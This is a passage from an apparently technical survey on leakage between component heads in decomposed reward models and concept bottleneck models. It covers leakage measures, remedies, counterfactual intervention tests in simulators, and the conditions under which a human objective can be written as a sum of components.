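In one of their examples, the class is 1 if either of two concepts is present. Suppose a model's output for concept 1 is 0.9 when that concept is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. With a threshold of 0.5 it is right about concept 1 every time, yet its output also reveals the class. If the concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the class has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 supplies 0.31 of those bits and the model's output supplies all of them, so CTL_1 is 0.5/0.81 = 0.62. (The outputs are invented. In the researchers' own run with very weak concept supervision, the outputs for concept 1 were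 distributed more like the class than like the concept.)

Equally accurate models can differ greatly in leakage. Two models for pictures of 3D shapes both predicted every concept and every class correctly. When the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, one model stayed as accurate as before, while the other's accuracy fell to 67 percentage points below what the true concepts allow. Across eight settings from five datasets, the correlation between this loss of accuracy and the CTL score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. For the ICL score, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was statistically significant in only five of the eight settings.

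Parisini and colleagues also varied the suspected causes one at a time. Removing concepts that the class depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear final layer for a non-linear task increased it in 7 of 9. This second case resembles a fixed sum of rewards that cannot express the true objective. Giving the concept loss more weight reduced leakage, as expected from the derivation, but leakage levelled off above zero. When that weight, λ, was about 10 or more, models either learned the task badly or began to leak more again.

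The floor may exist partly because binary labels let a model's outputs vary. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.99 both count as "present", so the model can store information in the difference while adding little to its loss. A reward head trained on exact numbers lacks this freedom, because any departure from the label adds to its loss. The scores therefore apply best to heads trained on yes-or-no labels, but even there a head can score high without carrying another component's meaning. If people label flights only as "high fuel" or "low fuel", a head that learns the actual amount may predict the total better than its labels do, which would raise its CTL score even if it responds only to fuel.

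Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the predicted concepts together give about the class beyond what all the true concepts give. They train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true and predicted concepts, then compare how well they predict the class. In the either-or example this measure is zero, because the two true concepts already determine the class. The measure detects information from outside the set of concepts, as when a component has no head, but not information that moves from one named head to another.

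Almost all tests of the measure used synthetic data with a known amount of leakage. In nearly all settings, its estimates fell as the leakage decreased. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier.

A third study, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025), argues that the design itself is at fault, because training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding anything else. A unit could in principle encode the whole image and still meet the requirement. On two datasets, the units of trained standard concept bottleneck models reduced uncertainty about factors that were neither concepts nor relevant to the class by 7% and 21%. A representation can therefore retain information that does not help with the task.

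### Overall and attribute heads in language-model reward models

In some language-model reward models, the heads are linked only through their shared trunk. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) attach an overall head and several attribute heads, such as helpfulness and verbosity, to one language model. They train the overall head on comparisons of whole answers and the attribute heads on numerical ratings. No part of the loss requires the attribute scores to add up to the overall score.

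Joint training made both kinds of head better at judging overall quality. In one setting with a 7-billion-parameter model, the overall head's score on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 68.5 to 77.8. The average of the attribute heads rose from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on another benchmark, RM-Bench.

These gains have two possible explanations. The comparisons may have given the trunk better features, which made every attribute head more accurate. Or the attribute heads may have come to measure overall quality, which would also make their average score higher on a test of overall quality. A theorem by Zhang and colleagues concerns only the average of the attribute scores, so it can't show which explanation is right. Checking each head against new ratings of its own attribute would help distinguish them, by showing whether, for example, the verbosity head still ranks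 answers by verbosity.

None of these studies measured leakage in a control agent. The nearest control evidence comes from the small monster and treasure grid, where Lu and colleagues found that heads trained on the true component rewards learned nearly correct input masks. This suggests that accurate labels can keep heads separate when no component is missing. The effect of a missing component would be easy to test in a simulator. A researcher could leave one of the lander's components without a head, keep it in the total, and plot the fuel head's error against the omitted component. If the derivation holds, the slope is 1/(λ + 2) when two heads remain.

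### The dispute over harmless leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation must split into a part that encodes the concept and a remainder, and R denotes all the remainders together. With X for the image, Y for the class and C for the true concepts, the conditions are:

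- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders hold everything about the class that the image contains and the concepts lack.
- Localisation: the concept part tells the final layer about as much about the class, given the rest of the representation, as the true concept does given the other true concepts.

His main example is a bird classifier with 22 labelled concepts and 500 unlabelled units. He trained it with an extra loss, the class error when the true concepts replace the predicted ones. It reached 73.3% accuracy, while a model restricted to the 22 concepts reached 47.6%. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. On average, they shared 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species, almost as many as two training runs of the restricted model shared (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was 2.0.

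Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in its "tumour grade", a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly erases that information too.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence that leakage is harmless. Espinosa Zarlenga relies partly on models that become more accurate when a person corrects their concepts. Some of these, called concept embedding models, compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector matching the true concept contained more information about the class than the other vector. Selecting it can therefore improve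 accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the concept means, so leakage may itself produce the good performance after corrections.

A later paper by Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), weakens the case further. It proves that corrections can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. The harm arises because the final layer learned to combine the remainders with the predicted concepts, including their mistakes, and a correction changes only the concepts. In experiments with simulated data, the harm from correcting every concept tended to grow with the share of the task that no concept covered. Similarly, in the two-head example, correcting both heads removes what they absorbed and leaves the total short by all of c.

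For rewards, it matters where the extra information is. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the 500 unlabelled units as leakage, but a separate, unlabelled reward head would not make the fuel head less faithful. A reward head outputs a single number, so any extra information in it is mixed into that number. If the fuel head's output includes a 2-point penalty for missing the pad, anyone who reads it gets the wrong number for fuel, and doubling the weight on fuel adds another 2 points to the penalty for missing the pad. This leakage may help the agent act well, but it still misleads people who use the label.

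### What each remedy gives up

Giving each head separate inputs, as in the monster and treasure grid, is the strongest guarantee against one head's output carrying another's meaning, provided one head's inputs do not reveal another's. This is not always possible, because heads often need the same inputs. Fuel can depend on the engines alone, but crashing and gentleness both depend on speed, so both of their heads need speed as an input.

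Another option is to train the heads on their labels alone and then freeze them. In the derivation this makes d_1 and d_2 zero, but the total then lacks all of c, so an agent trained on it would have no incentive to aim for the pad. If the designer fits the weights to overall scores afterwards, some of the error moves into the weights. For example, if landings off the pad tend to burn more fuel, the fitted weight on fuel will be too high. Freezing also preserves any shortcut a head learned from correlated data.

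Adding a residual head, which has no label, gives the missing component somewhere to go. If its output is r, training minimises

λ(d_1² + d_2²) + (d_1 + d_2 + r − c)²

The minimum is at d_1 = d_2 = 0 and r = c, so the labelled heads' outputs still match their labels and the total is right. The designer gives up a complete explanation, because part of each decision is now attributed to a bar marked "other". The size of that bar is useful because it shows how much of the reward the labels leave out.

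The residual head can also absorb reward that belongs to the labelled heads, especially in states without labels, where nothing determines how the reward is divided between them. A penalty on the size of the residual head's output limits this but lets some reward leak into the labelled heads again. With a penalty of μr², each labelled head absorbs c/(λ + 2 + λ/μ), which is about 8% of c for λ = 1 and μ = 0.1.

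Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss suggests a way to avoid that compromise. If the designer replaces the heads' outputs in the sum with the true a and b, the sum loss becomes (r − c)², which no longer depends on the labelled heads. The designer then needs numerical labels for the same landings that people scored as a whole. His classifiers also keep the ordinary class loss, so some pressure to leak remains. When Verghese and colleagues added the extra loss to bird classifiers with unlabelled units, the mean squared error of the concept predictions rose from 0.141 to 0.156.

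Binary outputs and information penalties both limit how much information an output can carry. Almudévar and colleagues introduce a penalty that pulls a concept's unit towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. The table compares a model trained with this penalty to a standard CBM and to a model that passes only binary concept predictions to its final layer. "Hidden" is the share of uncertainty about relevant but unlisted factors that the units remove, and "accuracy" is the accuracy of class predictions. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain pictures of simple objects, and CUB contains photographs of birds.

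| Model | MPI3D: hidden | MPI3D: accuracy | Shapes3D: hidden | Shapes3D: accuracy | CUB: hidden | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Binary outputs | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Weak penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

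Binary outputs left the hidden information in the units but kept the final layer from using it. The strong penalty removed that information on the two simpler datasets and lowered accuracy by about as much. The weak penalty's results on Shapes3D are less good than they look. A model that used only the listed concepts would reach about 30% accuracy there, so a model that scores 100% must still be leaking information about the class that the hidden-factor measure doesn't detect.

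Neither method helps much with numerical rewards. Binary outputs suit a crash component, which either applies or doesn't, but for a fuel component they would discard the amount burned. For a continuous concept, the penalty of Almudévar and colleagues is the squared distance between the unit and a multiple of the true value. For a reward head with numerical labels, this repeats the label loss, so strengthening the penalty has much the same effect as raising λ. Each head contains less of c, and more of c is missing from the total.

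## How can one test whether a component matches its label?

A good fit to the total reward can't show whether a remedy worked, because leaking heads can still add up to the right number. The designer has to test each head separately. The easiest tests need only a record of past flights. A stronger test changes one factor of a state in the simulator and measures which heads' outputs change.

### Signs and ranges

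A discounted sum of penalties cannot be positive, so a positive prediction from a penalty's value head is always an error. The maximum penalty also sets a lower limit. With γ = 0.99, a main-engine penalty of at most 0.3 points per step adds up to at most 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30 points, so the lander's main-engine value must lie between −30 and 0. A flight can incur the 100-point crash penalty only once, so the crash value must lie between −100 and 0.

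Heads in both lander studies failed the sign check, as described earlier. Juozapaitis and colleagues found errors that started with the optimiser, and such errors can then spread through the learning targets. For example, if a crash head wrongly predicts +2 in the next state and the crash reward at this step is 0, the target is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so the head learns a positive value for the current state too. HRA is especially prone to this because one positive error among a head's estimates for the four next actions is enough to raise its target.

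MacGlashan and colleagues enforced the sign of the crash value by changing its training target to

min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s',a'))

and adding a loss of half the prediction whenever the prediction was positive. The drift above zero was worst when they cut the agent's memory from 1,000,000 steps to 20,000, and they demonstrated the repair under that condition. Once training enforces a sign, though, a correct sign is no longer evidence that the head is right.

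The check also misses many errors. In the earlier example of braking or coasting, neither the crash component nor the fuel component is ever positive, so both would still pass if their labels were swapped.

### Predicted and collected returns

A designer with a record of each component's rewards can compare a value head's predictions with the rewards the agent then collected. At every step of a flight, they plot the prediction next to the discounted sum of the component's remaining rewards. A single flight can differ from the average by chance, so only a gap that recurs over many flights points to a fault.

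MacGlashan and colleagues found the flat landing head this way. After touchdown, every head predicted flat values, which matched the returns of most components but not of landing. Over the last 25 steps, the true landing value climbs from about 79 to 100 while the craft's eight readings stay the same. The best single prediction for those steps would have a typical error of about 6.4 points, close to the 5.61 that the researchers measured. More training could not have removed this kind of error.

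To confirm the diagnosis, they trained two new networks, one with the added time input and one without, on the landing returns of the same 2,000 flights. They then compared the two networks on 200 further landings.

This comparison tests a value head against the component reward it learned from. If a learned reward head supplied that reward, any leakage in the reward head is also in the collected returns, so the value head can match them perfectly despite the leakage. The comparison with exact values in Cliffworld has the same limit because it took the components as given. Testing a reward head requires an experiment.

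### The intervention test

In ordinary flights many things change together. A hard landing tends to be fast, tilted and off the pad, so watching the heads during such flights can't show which of these factors each one depends on. A counterfactual state intervention changes one factor and holds the rest fixed:

1. For each label, list the factors it covers, before looking at any outputs.
2. Collect states from the training data and from flights by the current agent.
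3. In each state, change one factor in the simulator by an amount that occurs in ordinary flights, and let the simulator recompute the agent's readings.
4. Record the output of every reward head before and after the change, including the heads that should not respond.
5. Average the sizes of the changes over all states, and enter them in a matrix with one row per head and one column per edit.

The average should use absolute changes, because a head whose output rises by 3 in half the states and falls by 3 in the others would otherwise average to zero and appear not to respond. Dividing each row by the usual spread of that head's output makes the rows comparable.

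If each label covers one distinct factor, the diagonal entries should be large and the others near zero. A large off-diagonal entry indicates leakage, while a small diagonal entry means that the head doesn't respond to the factor in its label. The lander's hand-written landing component would fail this second way, because moving a resting craft off the pad doesn't change its bonus.

Lin and colleagues used RD² to learn a monster component and a treasure component from the total reward, and the method's published predictions give a rough idea of such a matrix. The entries below are signed differences between the four printed examples. In a perfect matrix, adding a collision would change the monster head by −2, adding the treasure would change the treasure head by +2, and all other entries would be 0.

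| Head | Add collision, no treasure | Add collision, with treasure | Add treasure, no collision | Add treasure, with collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monster | −1.71 | −1.97 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Treasure | −0.25 | +0.07 | +1.74 | +2.06 |

When either event is added to a state with neither, about 13% of its effect appears in the wrong head, but almost none does if the other event is already present.

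These differences come from comparing table rows, not from controlled edits, which would keep the agent's position and action the same. The agent may be in a different cell, or moving in a different direction, in each example. Since RD²'s masks approached the correct ones, the treasure head's shift of −0.25 could well come from the agent's position rather than the monster.

The R-Mask predictions of Lu and colleagues, printed earlier, are better controlled because the state is fixed and only the move changes. Going left into the monster instead of up lowers the monster head's prediction by 1.89 and the treasure head's by 0.03. Going right to the treasure instead of up raises the treasure head's prediction by 1.98 and changes the monster head's by less than 0.01. This matrix is almost perfect, but both heads are off by 0.2 to 0.3 points for every move. The matrix doesn't show this error because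 it contains only differences, so a constant moved from one head to the other cancels.

Removing the monster, as described earlier, reveals such a constant, because the monster head should then output zero. Moving the agent around while the monster is far away reveals reward that depends on the agent's cell. The monster and treasure columns would miss this too. None of the control studies above fills in a complete matrix with controlled edits, although this would be easy in a simulated grid.

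### Edits that produce possible states

A network gives an output for any input, even one describing a lander whose legs touch the ground while it is high in the air. The output is hard to interpret because the head's training included nothing like that input.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, distinguish edits to game images by what they change. A distortion, such as a blurred patch, changes the pixels but not the game's state. A semantics-preserving edit, such as a mirror image, changes the state but keeps the concept under test. A "fat-hand" edit is meant to test one thing but changes other relevant things. To avoid distortions, the researchers changed the game's state and had the game render the new image.

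Their experiments concern saliency maps of game-playing agents, not reward heads, but they show how observation can mislead. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies near the player seemed more salient. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between one enemy's distance from the player and its saliency was −0.275 (p < 10⁻¹⁷). When the researchers moved that enemy nearer and farther away, the correlation was −0.028 and not significant. (The estimated slope was tiny in both cases.) When they altered the score displayed on the screen, the agent played worse by an amount that depended on the alteration, but the score's saliency hardly changed. Inspecting a saliency map therefore can't replace measuring how an edit changes the output. In the 11 papers they surveyed, only 3 of 46 claims based on saliency maps had further experimental support.

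Such edits need a simulator that can pause, change its state and resume. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that can do this in *Toybox*. Two of their cases show how an edit can go wrong. Enemies in the original Amidar seem to follow a lookup table, so if an experimenter moved an enemy, it would jump to its next scheduled position. In Breakout, they launched the ball in 72 directions, and the agent scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally. No player could have scored, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side and never reaches a brick.

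The lunar lander simulator stores the previous step's score to calculate the shaping reward. If an experimenter lifts the craft and then runs one step, the shaping reward includes the change in score caused by the lift. The experimenter therefore has to recalculate the stored score for the new height before running the step.

One can also change the agent's actions rather than the state and let the simulator run, which produces only possible states. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) uses alternative trajectories to explain a reward after training. The drawback for testing labels is that two trajectories usually differ in many factors.

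### Edits that change more than one factor

This problem is acute for language-model reward models, because a rewrite that changes the tone of an answer usually changes its wording and grammar too. *RATE* (2024) deals with it by having a language model rewrite an answer twice, first to change one attribute and then to change it back.

Suppose a short answer with typing errors scores 5.0. The model lengthens it and corrects the errors, which raises the score to 6.5. The model then shortens it without restoring the errors, and the score falls to 6.0. Comparing the first two versions suggests that length is worth 1.5 points. Comparing the last two gives 0.5, which is a better estimate because neither contains typing errors. The second comparison works only to the extent that both rewrites make the same unintended changes.

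In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to recognise attributes such as length and confidence inside a reward model, using rewrites that lengthen or shorten answers. They add a separate term for whatever the rewrites have in common, so that it doesn't count as part of any attribute.

A similar precaution would take little work in control tasks. The experimenter can run the editing routine but write the old value back, and check that every head's output stays the same. If an output changes, the routine itself is causing the change, and some entries in the matrix may have nothing to do with leakage. This check doesn't help when physics ties the factors together. Changing how gently a craft touches down, for example, also changes its speed or its angle. In that case it is better to put the tied factors in one column than to treat the edit as changing only one of them.

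### What to expect from a value head

A value head should respond to anything that affects its component later, so its off-diagonal entries should often be large. The correct entry is the change in the component's true value, which one can estimate by running the current policy many times from both the original and the edited state and subtracting the average returns.

This can take many flights. If the crash return is 0 in half of them and −60 in the other half, its standard deviation is 30. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 1 point takes 2 × 30² = 1,800 flights from each state. Using the same random numbers for both sets usually reduces the number needed, because much of the chance variation cancels.

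Testing the reward head and the value head separately often takes less work. The designer tests the reward head with edits, then tests the value head by comparing its predictions with collected returns. Some of the flights start from edited states so that rare situations occur often enough. Together these tests cover both conditions given earlier for a faithful value head.

### States that the trained agent reaches

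A head can be right about every training state and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict a single reward, without components, on an 11 × 11 grid. The goal is in one of two corners, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so "no goal is visible" predicts the reward as well as "the agent is on the goal". The network matched the true reward closely, and only hand-made pictures showed which rule it had learned.

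| Edited picture | Correct reward | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, and the agent has just reached one | 1 | Negative |

These pictures never occur in training, but they are still a fair test of the network if an agent could reach the states they show. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. An agent trained on this network's reward would head for that object and earn no true reward. Unfamiliar states that no policy can reach matter much less.

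In a version of the grid with goals in both corners, agents trained on the network's output did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even though the network had learned the wrong rule. Its output was close to 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. In Seaquest, the network had also learned a shortcut, predicting reward from changes in the displayed score. Removing the score made its predictions much noisier.

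| Seaquest | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 1,746 | 712 |
| Score removed | 934 | 540 |

An agent trained on the learned reward achieved 41% of the true-reward agent's result with the score displayed and 58% without it, so removing the main clue did not make the learned reward relatively worse. The researchers give no measure of variation between runs. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a head has learned the right thing. Michaud and colleagues consider it a weakness that their methods flag many changes in output that don't affect the policy. This is less of a weakness for labels, because people read the numbers themselves and will misjudge the fuel level if the fuel bar is wrong by 3 points, even if the agent flies perfectly.

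Training a policy also tends to expose the heads' errors, because it favours behaviour whose return the heads overestimate. Suppose 100 kinds of flight are equally good, and the errors in their predicted returns are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The return of the flight with the highest prediction is then overestimated by about 2.5 points on average. A designer should therefore fill in the matrix again with states from the trained agent and compare it with the matrix from the training data.

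Liu and colleagues made a comparable check on language models. They edited a reward model to depend less on superficial attributes, trained other models on it, and had an independent model judge the answers. The answers were less wordy and less flattering, with about the same quality. The method ranks the attributes again for each new dataset, because an attribute that strongly affects the score in one dataset may matter little in another. A component's matrix can change between policies for the same reason.

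### How much a clean matrix establishes

If a head passes in each of 200 randomly chosen states, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1.5% of states drawn the same way. This figure applies only to the edits that the designer tried, and it doesn't apply to the states that a later policy visits.

Editing one factor at a time misses leakage that depends on two factors together, such as a fuel head that changes only when the craft is both tilted and off the pad. The lander's eight readings form only 28 pairs, so a designer could test them all. Testing every pair is impractical with images, where even a list of single factors is likely to be incomplete. For example, few people would have thought to list the displayed score in Seaquest. Michaud and colleagues found it with saliency maps, and they recommend using the maps to decide what to test and edits to test it. Atrey and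 colleagues likewise conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining.

A clean matrix also doesn't establish what a label should mean. The designer can check "fuel" by comparing the size of each change with the amount of fuel burned, but checking "gentle" requires showing people the original and edited landings and asking which was gentler. If people disagree about whether a bounce makes a landing less gentle, more edits won't resolve the disagreement.

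### Correcting one head at a time

Replacing a faulty head's output with the correct value can make the total reward less accurate, because errors in different heads can cancel. Suppose the fuel head is 3 points too high, the crash head is 3 points too low, and no component is missing. The total is then correct. If the designer corrects only the fuel head, the total will be 3 points too low until they correct the crash head too.

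If two heads have errors d_1 and d_2 in opposite directions, correcting the first alone makes the total less accurate unless |d_1| is at least twice |d_2|. Correcting the second alone does the same unless |d_2| is at least twice |d_1|. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one of the two corrections makes the total less accurate.

The predictions printed in the RD² paper are a real example. The table shows the error in the total after each correction, calculated from the heads' rounded outputs.

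| Event | No correction | Treasure head corrected | Monster head corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Monster only | 0.00 | +0.14 | −0.14 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.04 | −0.15 | +0.11 | 0 |
| Both | +0.08 | +0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |

Seven of the eight single corrections increase the size of the error, and the eighth leaves it the same. The errors are small here, but one would expect this pattern from any method that trains heads mainly on their sum.

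Verghese and colleagues found that correcting the concepts in a concept-based image classifier one by one often makes its predictions worse along the way. They trained classifiers on photographs of birds, with 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In classifiers trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss, which penalises class errors after full correction, correcting all 50 concepts slightly improved the predictions on average. But 91.2% of the orders included a point where the predictions were worse than with no corrections.

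The researchers then added another loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the class prediction worse. It lowered the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, and the average worst increase in class error (measured as a loss) fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Class accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

The researchers suggest that a single correction can give the classifier's final layer a combination of inputs that never occurred in training, as an impossible state can. A reward with fixed weights has no trained final layer, so this explanation applies only if another network, such as a policy, takes the heads' outputs as its input. But even in a fixed sum, a correction can do harm if it removes an error that was cancelling another.

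If an agent flies worse after one head is corrected, the corrected head may still be right, and the old error may have been hiding a fault in another head. Worse flight is therefore no reason to restore the old head. Until the other heads have passed their own tests, a designer can keep training the agent with the old total and use the corrected fuel head only to report fuel.

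## When is a human objective not a sum?

The tests so far check whether each head is right, on the assumption that correct heads add up to the correct total. That assumption fails if the person's preferences can't be written as a sum. For example, a courier company may care about a drone's speed mainly when the flight is safe. Then a head that responds only to speed and one that responds only to safety cannot add up to what the company wants, however accurate each is.

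### A test with two gambles

Suppose a flight is either fast (1) or slow (0), and either safe (1) or unsafe (0). U(speed, safety) is the person's utility, a number for how much they value the result. A fair coin decides the outcome of two gambles:

- The all-or-nothing gamble gives a flight that is fast and safe, or one that is slow and unsafe.
- The one-of-two gamble gives a flight that is fast but unsafe, or one that is safe but slow.

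Both gambles give a 50% chance of a fast flight and a 50% chance of a safe one. If U = u_1(speed) + u_2(safety), expected utility depends only on those chances, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The person must then be indifferent between the gambles.

The converse holds too. Suppose the person is indifferent between such gambles for every pair of levels x and y, compared with fixed reference levels x⁰ and y⁰:

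1. Indifference means that U(x,y) + U(x⁰,y⁰) = U(x,y⁰) + U(x⁰,y).
2. Rearranging gives U(x,y) = U(x,y⁰) + [U(x⁰,y) − U(x⁰,y⁰)].

The first term on the right depends only on x and the bracket only on y, so U is a sum. Fishburn (1965), in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets*, defined independence through indifference between special pairs of gambles and proved that it makes utility a sum for any number of attributes. He assumed only that the person's preferences between gambles follow expected utility. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives calls the condition additive independence. The condition requires preferences between gambles to depend only on each attribute's own probabilities, not on which levels occur together.

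### What an additive fit hides

Suppose the company's utilities are U(0,0) = 0, U(1,0) = U(0,1) = 0.3 and U(1,1) = 1. The all-or-nothing gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 and the one-of-two gamble has 0.3, so no sum matches these utilities exactly. The table shows the sum that best fits the four flights by least squares.

| Flight | True utility | Best-fitting sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and unsafe | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
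| Fast and unsafe | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Slow and safe | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Fast and safe | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The sum gives both gambles 0.4, so the company's preference for the all-or-nothing gamble disappears. This can change decisions. A flight that is certain to be fast and unsafe is worth 0.3 to the company, below the all-or-nothing gamble's 0.5, but the sum rates the two equally. A check of overall accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because the sum's values correlate at 0.96 with the true ones.

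The fitted sum gives speed and safety 0.5 points each, which looks reasonable, but speed is worth 0.3 on an unsafe flight and 0.7 on a safe one, so 0.5 is wrong for both. As with the functional ANOVA, the fitted value also depends on how often flights are safe. If 90% of both fast and slow flights are safe, speed gets 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, and if only 10% are safe, it gets 0.34.

A speed head that also receives information about safety could output 0.3 on unsafe flights and 0.7 on safe ones, which would make the total exact. That head would leak, because it would absorb the missing component, the interaction between speed and safety. A designer could instead add a component worth 0.4 for flights that are both fast and safe. The total would again be a sum, but the new term would depend on two attributes, whereas additive independence concerns sums whose terms each depend on one.

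### Choices without risk

A weaker condition is enough if people only choose between certain outcomes. Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, which appeared in print in 1960, considered when some sum puts all outcomes in the right order. With at least three attributes that matter to the person, and preferences that change continuously over connected ranges, the condition is preferential independence. It requires that for any group of attributes, the person's ranking of their levels stays the same whatever the fixed levels of the others. (With two attributes, a sum requires a further condition.)

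A human objective is not a sum when the preference between some attributes depends on another. Someone may prefer a slow, gentle flight to a fast, rough one when a drone carries eggs, and the reverse when it carries gravel. No sum of separate terms for speed, gentleness and cargo can order these flights correctly.

Debreu's condition is weaker because it only concerns order. Adding 1 for speed and 1 for safety gives the four flights in the table 0, 1, 1 and 2 points, which ranks them correctly. Choices between flights whose outcomes are certain could not reveal the interaction.

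A product of positive scores also meets Debreu's condition but not the stronger one for gambles. Multiplying scores for speed, safety and comfort ranks outcomes in the same order as adding their logarithms. Suppose comfort is fixed at 1, while speed and safety can each score 1 or 4. The all-or-nothing gamble, with equal chances of both scoring 4 or both scoring 1, has an expected product of (16 + 1)/2 = 8.5. The one-of-two gamble, in which exactly one of them scores 4, has an expected product of 4. Yet the expected sum of logarithms is the same for both gambles. Control agents maximise an expectation in environments that involve chance, so an objective generally has to meet the stronger condition before it can be written as a sum for them.

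### Complements, vetoes, thresholds, priority and fairness

A human objective is not a sum when its components interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Within a sum, each component can have any shape. A speed penalty may be zero up to a limit and then grow with the square of the excess, and a battery penalty may jump at 10% charge. To check for an interaction, a designer can ask how much the same change in speed should change the reward on a safe flight and on an unsafe one. In a sum, the two amounts must be equal, whatever the shape of the speed component.

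The table shows how some common patterns score in the gamble test. A and B are any two goals.

| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | All-or-nothing | One-of-two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complements: each goal makes the other worth more | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Veto: nothing counts without B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Threshold: one goal is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

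Designers often replace a veto with a large penalty. If an unsafe flight loses 1,000 points and speed can add at most 1, the agent will never choose a flight that is certain to be unsafe. But it will still trade some safety for speed, accepting up to 0.1 percentage points more risk of an unsafe flight in return for 1 point of speed.

A person who puts safety strictly first and uses speed only to break ties would reject any increase in risk, however small, no matter how much speed it gained. No finite weights on safety and speed can express that preference. Yet this person passes the gamble test, because both gambles give the same chance of safety and the same chance of speed. The test misses some objectives that aren't sums because it is only valid for preferences that follow expected utility.

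Fairness matters when A and B are parcels for two different people. Both gambles give each person a 50% chance of a parcel, but someone who dislikes unequal outcomes will prefer the gamble that delivers both parcels or neither over the one that always delivers exactly one. A weighted sum of the two people's utilities cannot express that preference. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group's utility must be such a sum if the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever each member's expected utility is the same in both. Anyone who objects to the second gamble because it always leaves somebody out rejects that premise.

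### What people choose

von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, ran the gamble test on 18 people, with gasoline and ground beef as the attributes. Participants knew that they would play some of the gambles for real. In the comparisons below, a coin toss gave either 16 gallons of gasoline or none, and either a larger or a smaller amount of beef. The balanced gamble paired the gasoline with the smaller amount of beef, and the extreme gamble paired it with the larger. Each row covers 36 answers, two per person.

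| Pounds of beef | Preferred balanced | Indifferent | Preferred extreme | Average advantage of balanced, in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 83% | 14% | 3% | $0.75 |
| 5 or 10 | 59% | 22% | 19% | $0.90 |
| 0 or 10 | 81% | 8% | 11% | $1.23 |

If people's objective were a sum, they would have been indifferent throughout. Most people preferred a more even result to a chance of winning everything or nothing, the reverse of the courier company's preference. Reversing the order of the gambles made little difference. When the amount of beef was the same on both sides of the coin, so the two gambles were equivalent, almost everyone was indifferent, which suggests people understood the task.

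One participant was indifferent in every comparison because he had noticed how von Winterfeldt built the gambles and worked out their average value. He said the stakes were too small to matter. When all the amounts were ten times larger, he answered like most of the others.

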